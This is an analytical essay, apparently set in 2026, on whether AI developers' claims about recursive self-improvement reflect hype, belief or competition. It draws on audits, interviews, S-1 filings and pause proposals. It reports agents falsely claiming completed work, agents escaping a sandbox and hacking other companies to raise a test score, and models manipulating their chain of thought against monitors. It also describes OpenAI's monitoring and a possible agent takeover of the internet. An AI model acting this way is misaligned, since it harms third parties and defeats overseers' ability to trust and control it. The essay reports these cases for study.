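In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do more than well-defined tasks. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent the central question of each paper and asked the paper's authors, who had already spent months on that question, to grade the result.

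One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other asked for an alarm that would go off when a model for tables of data became materially less accurate on new data. The authors helped set budgets they thought would be enough for a substantial answer. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

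The authors scored the papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving the paper on personality a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and assembled complete papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

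The problems began when those ideas failed. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it then argued that no method of the kind could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, often for the reasons the graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

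Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own answers and knew that AI had written the papers. The software bug also forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working context. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of their core team were known for doubting that RSI would soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. They repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. That agent failed in much the same way, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

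Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports an October test in which nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each worked on open problems from 15 papers. All 135 submissions failed the rubric written for their particular line of research, and 83 missed the targets a scientist had specified. Because every submission failed, the rubric results don't show how far short the agents fell. More lenient marking found a few near misses, with GPT-6 Astra doing best. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed work. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Agents may therefore vary a good deal in honesty, which makes it riskier for a company to let AI judge how well its agents are doing.

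Salvaggio cites the study of unpublished papers as evidence against RSI and writes that, engineering aside, the models "failed spectacularly". This is a little strong, since the graders found minor results that interested them. The study also doesn't contradict OpenAI's September claim, which was about success on well-defined tasks, because the models in the study were given open questions. Pachocki had said in the spring that people would still have to supply the specific ideas, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues found. Their results are evidence against taking "research intern" to mean a researcher who needs only a little more experience. How much the results matter for RSI depends on how much AI progress requires open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know.

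### Caveats and proofs as a defence

Developers can point out that critics drew much of their evidence from the companies' own publications. Anthropic warned against taking its code figures at face value. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but noted that its computing power had also grown, which might explain part of the rise.

Caveats are not always evidence against hype, however. The New Inquiry's *Notes on "Notes on Hype"* summarises the scholar Devon Powers's account of hype as "contaminated publicity" that gets past people's defences by seeming to disown itself. Altman's "we may be totally wrong" could work this way, since it makes him sound candid without committing him to anything. Specific unfavourable numbers, such as OpenAI's figures on human intervention, are different because critics can quote them against the company for years.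 Such numbers are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not simply hide their weaknesses, but they don't justify giving a modest result a grand name.

The strongest reply comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and a computer has checked every step. Nobody can reasonably describe a system that contributes to such a proof as just a faster way to write code, so that version of the charge fails.

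But the problem was unusually well suited to AI. A mathematician had posed it long ago, everybody agreed that it mattered, and software could verify the answer. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an idea. The proof also came too late to support the early claims. Whether a statement is hype depends on the evidence its speaker had at the time, so a result from November 2026 can't show that a claim from June 2025 was well supported, even if it makes the claim look prescient.

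By that standard, the charge fits some claims better than others. It best fits Zuckerberg's claim of "glimpses" of self-improvement, since he offered no evidence and published it just before speaking to investors. Altman's announcement that the takeoff had started also went well beyond the reports of productivity he cited. OpenAI's declaration about its intern was accurate by the company's own definition, but OpenAI chose an impressive name, set no threshold for success and judged the result itself. The charge is hardest to make against Anthropic's essay, because the company defined RSI strictly and denied having reached it, so critics have to dispute its forecast instead.

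## What developers say in private, to auditors and to investors

If developers talk about RSI mainly to sell something, they should make weaker claims in anonymous interviews, to auditors and in prospectuses than they do on their blogs. A developer that exaggerates on its blog risks little more than ridicule. It gains nothing by exaggerating in an anonymous interview, an auditor who can see its data may catch the exaggeration, and exaggerating in a prospectus could cost it billions of dollars.

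### Anonymous interviews with researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews happened to take place after Altman and Zuckerberg made their claims about self-improvement that summer and before OpenAI announced its target dates. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

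Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path to it, in which models become very good at programming and then at research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so many who took RSI seriously still had doubts about an intelligence explosion.

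All seven current company employees said that people at work regularly discussed automating AI research, and one was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers unprompted. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome.

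One former employee attributed the difference to experience, since people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. More skeptical interviewees said companies have a reason to overpromise because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers. Some company staff acknowledged that believers are also more likely to join. University opinion isn't neutral either. One company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

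A start-up founder said that many researchers care mainly about superintelligence, but that their companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to manage investors' expectations. If that is right, the belief explanation could be true of the staff while competition explains what the companies publish.

The most telling private remark came from a researcher at a frontier developer who had nothing to sell to the interviewer. The researcher described planning on the assumption that METR's time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. That would be about 20 months, or spring 2027, but the best models reached about 40 hours in November 2026.

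The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed. They found some through searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from the AI safety training programme that funded the study. People who worry about RSI were therefore easier to find and probably more willing to talk. Even if the seven employees had been a random sample, their unanimity would prove little about the exact share of company researchers who regularly discuss automated research. If that share were only 65%, all seven would still report such discussions about 5% of the time.

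The interviews are strong evidence that at least some people inside the companies saw RSI as more than a slogan. They are much weaker evidence about chief executives, who decide what a company announces and when.

### Emails from OpenAI's first weeks

Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left, have exposed some of its founders' correspondence. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an essay in which Scott Alexander had questioned the company's promise of openness. Alexander worried that if a "hard takeoff" (a very fast intelligence explosion) was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything might help somebody reckless build AI first. Sutskever concluded, and Musk agreed ("Yup"), that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that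 sharing its science was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

Sutskever did not write this for the public, so it is good evidence that OpenAI's founders discussed runaway self-improvement as a practical matter nine years before Altman advertised it. It also shows that Sutskever feared a takeoff while treating a public principle partly as a way to attract staff.

Court documents are biased because each side releases what helps its case. OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to rebut Musk's charge that it had abandoned its founding promises. Musk was also a major funder who already feared AI, so Sutskever had some reason to take the scenario seriously when writing to him. The email dates from 2016, so it can't explain why OpenAI began to speak publicly in 2025.

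### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and four expected them to release such models. The more often developers keep these models internal, the more outsiders will depend on the people to whom a company gives access.

Anthropic gave METR access to staff and internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not try out the unreleased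 models itself, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate included unreleased models, which METR could date by when most of Anthropic's staff got access. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7. It also made it harder to argue that Anthropic had just made one big jump with Claude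 Mythos Preview.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reported that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no change, so the published data alone cannot establish a doubling.

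METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

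Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

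The terms of the November assessment were at least better than some earlier ones. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions.

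METR's conclusion is also more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration. He says another outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The audit's finding was closer to what Anthropic's staff had been saying, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the company had been inflating its progress. But Anthropic invited the audit while preparing to sell shares, and may have been fairly sure that the answer would please investors.

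No comparable audit covers OpenAI's claims. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they were testing how well it monitors its AI agents.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

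Taken literally, that guess puts AI's contribution below a factor of two. Suppose Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would improve them 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's LessWrong thread that began that year, responded to METR with an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI agents. Scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's scores show a similar speedup in late 2025, followed by fairly steady growth. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement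 learning a year later than OpenAI.

This reading fits the lower industry-wide figure of 1.4, and METR suspected that Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow. But METR had interviewed the people doing the work and seen the redacted measurements, and still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. Future progress could help distinguish the two explanations, since a delayed gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a new, steady trend, while RSI should speed it up further.

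Staff gave a far larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A productivity gain of that size can still be consistent with only a doubling of progress, as Cotra (2026) showed with a rough model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

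Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve by more than twice the old rate to double overall progress, and Cotra assumed two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

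labour speed-up = (speed-up in methods)²

This gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guessed the current figure might be about ten. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, but it means an employee could say "12 times" in private and the company could say "about twice" in a report without either exaggerating.

### The August report in two versions

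METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of a series on the dangers of its models. According to Brinsa, the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

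Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close to two Anthropic was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

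METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The charitable reading is that Anthropic does not inflate its claims. It was about to sell shares and could have announced that AI had roughly doubled the speed of its research, but it made a smaller claim. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for also revealing things it did not have to disclose, some of them alarming, in the report containing that claim.

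The less charitable reading is that a factor of two would have been inconvenient for Anthropic. Cotra explains that the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To cross it, Anthropic must see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than, say, more computing power. Crossing the threshold brings further duties, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure of 1.97 to one of 2.03.

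An earlier episode gives this reading some support. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it. Both errors made its AI look less worrying. They may have been honest mistakes, but a company eager to exaggerate would be more likely to make errors with the opposite effect.

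Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. METR's figures don't quite settle this, because they use a different baseline from Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a 1.9-fold speed-up would be about 1.6-fold under the policy.

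On either reading of the August report, Anthropic told the public less than it privately thought possible, which counts against the hype explanation. The less charitable reading is still consistent with a company that plays down its progress where a large number creates obligations and promotes it where a large number attracts customers. Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicised its eightfold rise in code per engineer, but it attached a caveat to that figure, so its caution was not limited to safety reports.

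### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 falls under the US Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who buy shares in the offering sue the company if the document contained a false statement that mattered to investors, or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had made a false claim about recursive self-improvement and the truth brought the share price down from $83 to $60, buyers of the 980 million shares it sold could sue for $22.5 billion in losses, assuming they all still held their shares and all sued.

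The law is more lenient toward forecasts and opinions. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case, the US Supreme Court held that a company is not liable just because a sincere opinion turns out to be wrong. It can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. A court could therefore ask whether Anthropic believed what it wrote about RSI and what evidence it had.

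Mowshowitz saw RSI (or "closing the loop") as the core of the business plan in the S-1, and added that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Under the hype explanation, bold claims should disappear from a document like this, but this one stayed in. Still, a plan without a date or a measure is hard to prove false. A shareholder would have to show that Anthropic wasn't trying, and its spending suggests that it was. Under the competition explanation, Anthropic would also be expected to make this claim to investors, so the claim does little to show whether the motive is competition or belief.

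By contrast, the law encourages companies to include warnings. A company may be sued if a danger it left out materialises, and it loses almost nothing by listing one because investors expect a long list. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or 28%. In SpaceX's filing they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15% at most. Anthropic's list runs from losing key staff to AI that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A lawyer might have advised the company to include all of these risks even without believing in them.

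Readers disagreed about the tone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, downplaying the danger to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with Anthropic's other statements. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic toned down its warnings for investors but kept the ambition, which would make sense if it thought the ambition would attract buyers and the warnings might deter some.

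Anthropic's amendment of 2 November is better evidence than the original list because it is specific about the company's own experience. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), it based this on internal estimates and expectations for its next models, and had concluded that no existing model had met the threshold. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its research in the past, and might be slow again. IT之家 added that skeptics would see the filing as partly promotional.

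The amendment is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic believed it was near a twofold speed-up. Anthropic referred to internal estimates, which a court could order it to produce, and its statement would be false if those estimates did not exist or did not support it. It also admitted a lapse that reflects badly on its management. A company that only wanted legal cover could have written that AI might one day speed up its research. Believing that a twofold speed-up was near is still much weaker than believing that full RSI was near, and Anthropic told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight.

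Three days later, METR published its view that models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work before publication, so it had presumably seen a draft. Anthropic may have added the warning because the report was coming. The wording could matter in court, because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on that ground over the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic could answer that it sincerely judged that the models had not crossed the threshold, that METR had said only that a crossing was plausible, and that the figures were still being evaluated.

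A lawsuit of that kind, or a congressional subpoena, might also reveal the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The journalist Kelsey Piper has urged Congress to subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the suggestion.

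## What developers did afterwards

Much of what the companies did next is public. OpenAI and Anthropic had AI agents do more of their research, and OpenAI interrupted some of its training. Both companies called for limits on their own industry and offered outsiders more access. Any of these actions that were expensive are evidence against the hype explanation, but, as in the table of predictions, they rarely show whether the companies were motivated by belief or competition.

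### Researchers and computing power

OpenAI organised its research around its target of building an automated researcher. Heaven reported in March 2026 that the company had made this its "North Star" for the next few years and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

Pachocki also wrote that with more focus OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but that it did not prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research felt more urgent. Mathematics would have suited a company that only wanted attention, since a famous proof makes headlines and outsiders can check it. The choice is therefore evidence against hype as the motive, though Pachocki is the only source for it. It fits belief and competition equally well, and he gave both motives himself when he wrote about urgency and the need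 to stay at the frontier.

OpenAI's researchers also use a lot of computing power that the company could otherwise sell. At the customer prices in OpenAI's progress report, a researcher in the top tenth by usage would use more than $1.75 million worth of AI in a year of 250 working days. That is about four to six times the base salary OpenAI advertised for its RSI team. The true cost to OpenAI is lower, but few companies would spend on this scale for show. They might well do it for ordinary commercial reasons, though, since a company that sells coding agents would test them on its own staff whatever it thought about RSI.

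Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This figure is much less flattering than the 80% of merged code that Anthropic publicised in June, but more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic encouraged competitors to publish similar figures, which would be most awkward for companies that had fallen behind.

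All this shows what the companies focused on, but not what share of their budgets they spent on it. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called a report published that October "a rare look" at how companies were trying to build self-improving AI. Without regular figures on staff and computing power, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved substantial resources to this work or just renamed existing teams.

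### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a locked environment, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs as two of the victims. By August, Fortune (2026) listed the victims as Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI had not named.

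OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

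On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. From then on, a separate restriction limited Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

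Those percentages are enough to work out how much the restriction slowed this work overall. Let A be the computing power that Astra-class models had been using and O the amount that other models had been using. Then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so O was about 2.9 times A, and Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total. The total fell by only about 2%. As OpenAI put it, computing power under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The restriction slowed work on one model and left the company training others at nearly the same rate.

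The restriction still served a purpose despite the substitution, because OpenAI was worried about Astra's hacking abilities in particular, and moving work to weaker models reduces that danger. These figures don't cover the July pause, which probably disrupted OpenAI's work more than the August restriction did. OpenAI reported a sharp fall in computing for reinforcement learning after 20 July, and most of the computing that Astra-class models used until 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. But the delay to the product was short. According to Kahn, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after it restricted the model.

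OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a sum. Automated monitors now look for signs of misbehaviour whenever the company's stronger models use tools in training or testing. The monitors can page staff, who must stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, the extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors on.

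OpenAI accepted these consequences without waiting for its rivals, so the pause was harder to fake than most of what developers have said. But it may be only weak evidence that OpenAI believed full RSI was near. A company that thought full RSI was a century away would also stop and repair its systems after its software had broken into other businesses, if only to avoid lawsuits. If a company that believed RSI was near would have paused 95% of the time, and one that didn't would have paused 85% of the time, the pause would raise the odds that OpenAI believed it by a factor of only about 1.1. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI took the danger from its present models seriously. Altman told a podcast that this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", as Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported.

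### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic had made its own offer of restraint in June, before the attack. Axios called the company the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted governments as well as developers to take part. Anthropic would join only if the others verifiably did.

Meeting the condition would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this with nuclear weapons treaties and conceded that cheating would be easier because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as quoted by To Vima. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

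An offer with such a condition costs little to make. Suppose six developers all have to agree, each has a 70% chance of doing so, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all six agree is then about 12%. If a pause would cost Anthropic $10 billion, the expected cost of the promise is about $1.2 billion, and less if nobody can work out how to verify compliance. Meta is one of the six, and Semafor has already reported that Zuckerberg disagreed with the July petition on pacing AI development, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

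A sincerely worried company might make the same offer, because developers face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both rather pause together than race, but each would do best by racing while the other paused and worst by pausing alone. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. They can avoid this outcome through a verified agreement, but not through a promise by one of them to stop alone. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, described colleagues who feel caught in this trap. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in "enormous harm" if they continue (ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026)).

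Both motives produce the same promise, so a more useful question is whether Anthropic then tried to bring about the condition. It made some effort. It planned to bring policymakers and researchers together to discuss verification, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for exemptions from competition law so that developers could coordinate. But by 30 November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wanted to slow down, but he evidently no longer expected anyone to take up the most striking part of the June offer.

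In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a test that didn't depend on rivals, in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else use it. He complained that Anthropic had done the opposite, keeping its best model for its own research while hindering others who tried to use it for the same purpose. Howard, who does not want to slow recursive self-improvement, meant to show that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words.

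His test is less decisive than it looks, because Anthropic's researchers could still have improved their models without AI, and a rival given access might have used the model to overtake the company. A sincere company that thought itself more careful than its rivals would refuse those terms, and so would a company protecting its lead. But Anthropic's restriction is evidence against hype, because the company had to turn away some uses that customers might have paid for. That makes sense only if it thought the model could speed up a competitor's research.

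### Proposals for slowing down

Between September and December 2026, leaders of both companies went beyond offering to pause and proposed limits. On 6 September, Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

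| Proposal | What binds the speaker now | Extra cost compared with rivals | Condition for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 6 September | OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed", by its own judgment | Possibly large, if OpenAI slows alone | Auditors, governments or international bodies enforce shared standards |
| Amodei, 12 September | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic | Small, because Altman promised the same | Competition-law waivers and agreement between governments |
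| Amodei, 30 November | Voluntary "first steps" towards his principles | Unclear | Congress passes a law |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Nothing specific | None until others agree | Developers agree on limits and a way to measure them |

OpenAI checks its models' intentions mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. This was his most damaging statement for OpenAI, since it would not reassure customers or regulators, and the company published it days after it began releasing Astra. It is therefore good evidence that Pachocki was worried. But his promise to withhold scaling sets no threshold, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. Kahn also found the argument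 circular, because Pachocki thought the best reason to keep building more powerful AI quickly was to defend against powerful AI.

Amodei gave two reasons for his appeal. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack could have happened at any developer. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The 12 months end in September 2027, but the absence of a takeover by then would not refute his forecast, because he said only that one might be possible.

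He also explained why he had changed his mind. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he had wondered what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. His position is coherent, but doubting the value of a pause would also have been convenient for Anthropic in 2023, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

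Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus, its S-1, as saying that it would accept evaluators by itself but would pace development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic therefore told investors and the public the same thing, as one would expect if it was sincere. No slowdown was visible by 29 October, when METR finished the audit that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But that estimate covered a whole year, so it could not have shown a change made in September.

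Amodei's November principles would bind Anthropic more tightly if they became law. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and slower development overall. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposed broadly overriding state laws and said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In June, OpenAI had asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety.

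These positions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted light rules. They also fit its earlier conduct. In *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) described the company as having chosen not to use the usual methods of winning the administration's favour. Anthropic could still have wanted protection from rivals, because if every developer has to slow down equally, the leader is more likely to stay ahead.

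A simple version of the competition explanation doesn't easily explain the speed limit. A month earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop. A law against full RSI would ban the most extreme version of that plan and rule out the runaway victory that might justify an enormous share price. But it would also remove the danger of losing to a rival that closed the loop first, and Anthropic might reasonably accept smaller gains in exchange for that protection.

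Amodei published the principles ten days after Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November. If the company had talked about RSI only to sell those shares, it could have stopped by then. Founders and staff still owned shares and would gain from a higher price, but a proposal to restrict the company's own research was unlikely to raise the price.

Mowshowitz and others wanted more than Amodei's essay proposed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thought an international agreement was probably necessary and wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. If Lifland is right, a company could sincerely support everything in Amodei's essay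 and still do too little through poor judgment.

### An argument about the yardstick

Altman and Brockman's proposal needs a way to measure how capable a model is, and the measure they suggested, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, its perplexity is

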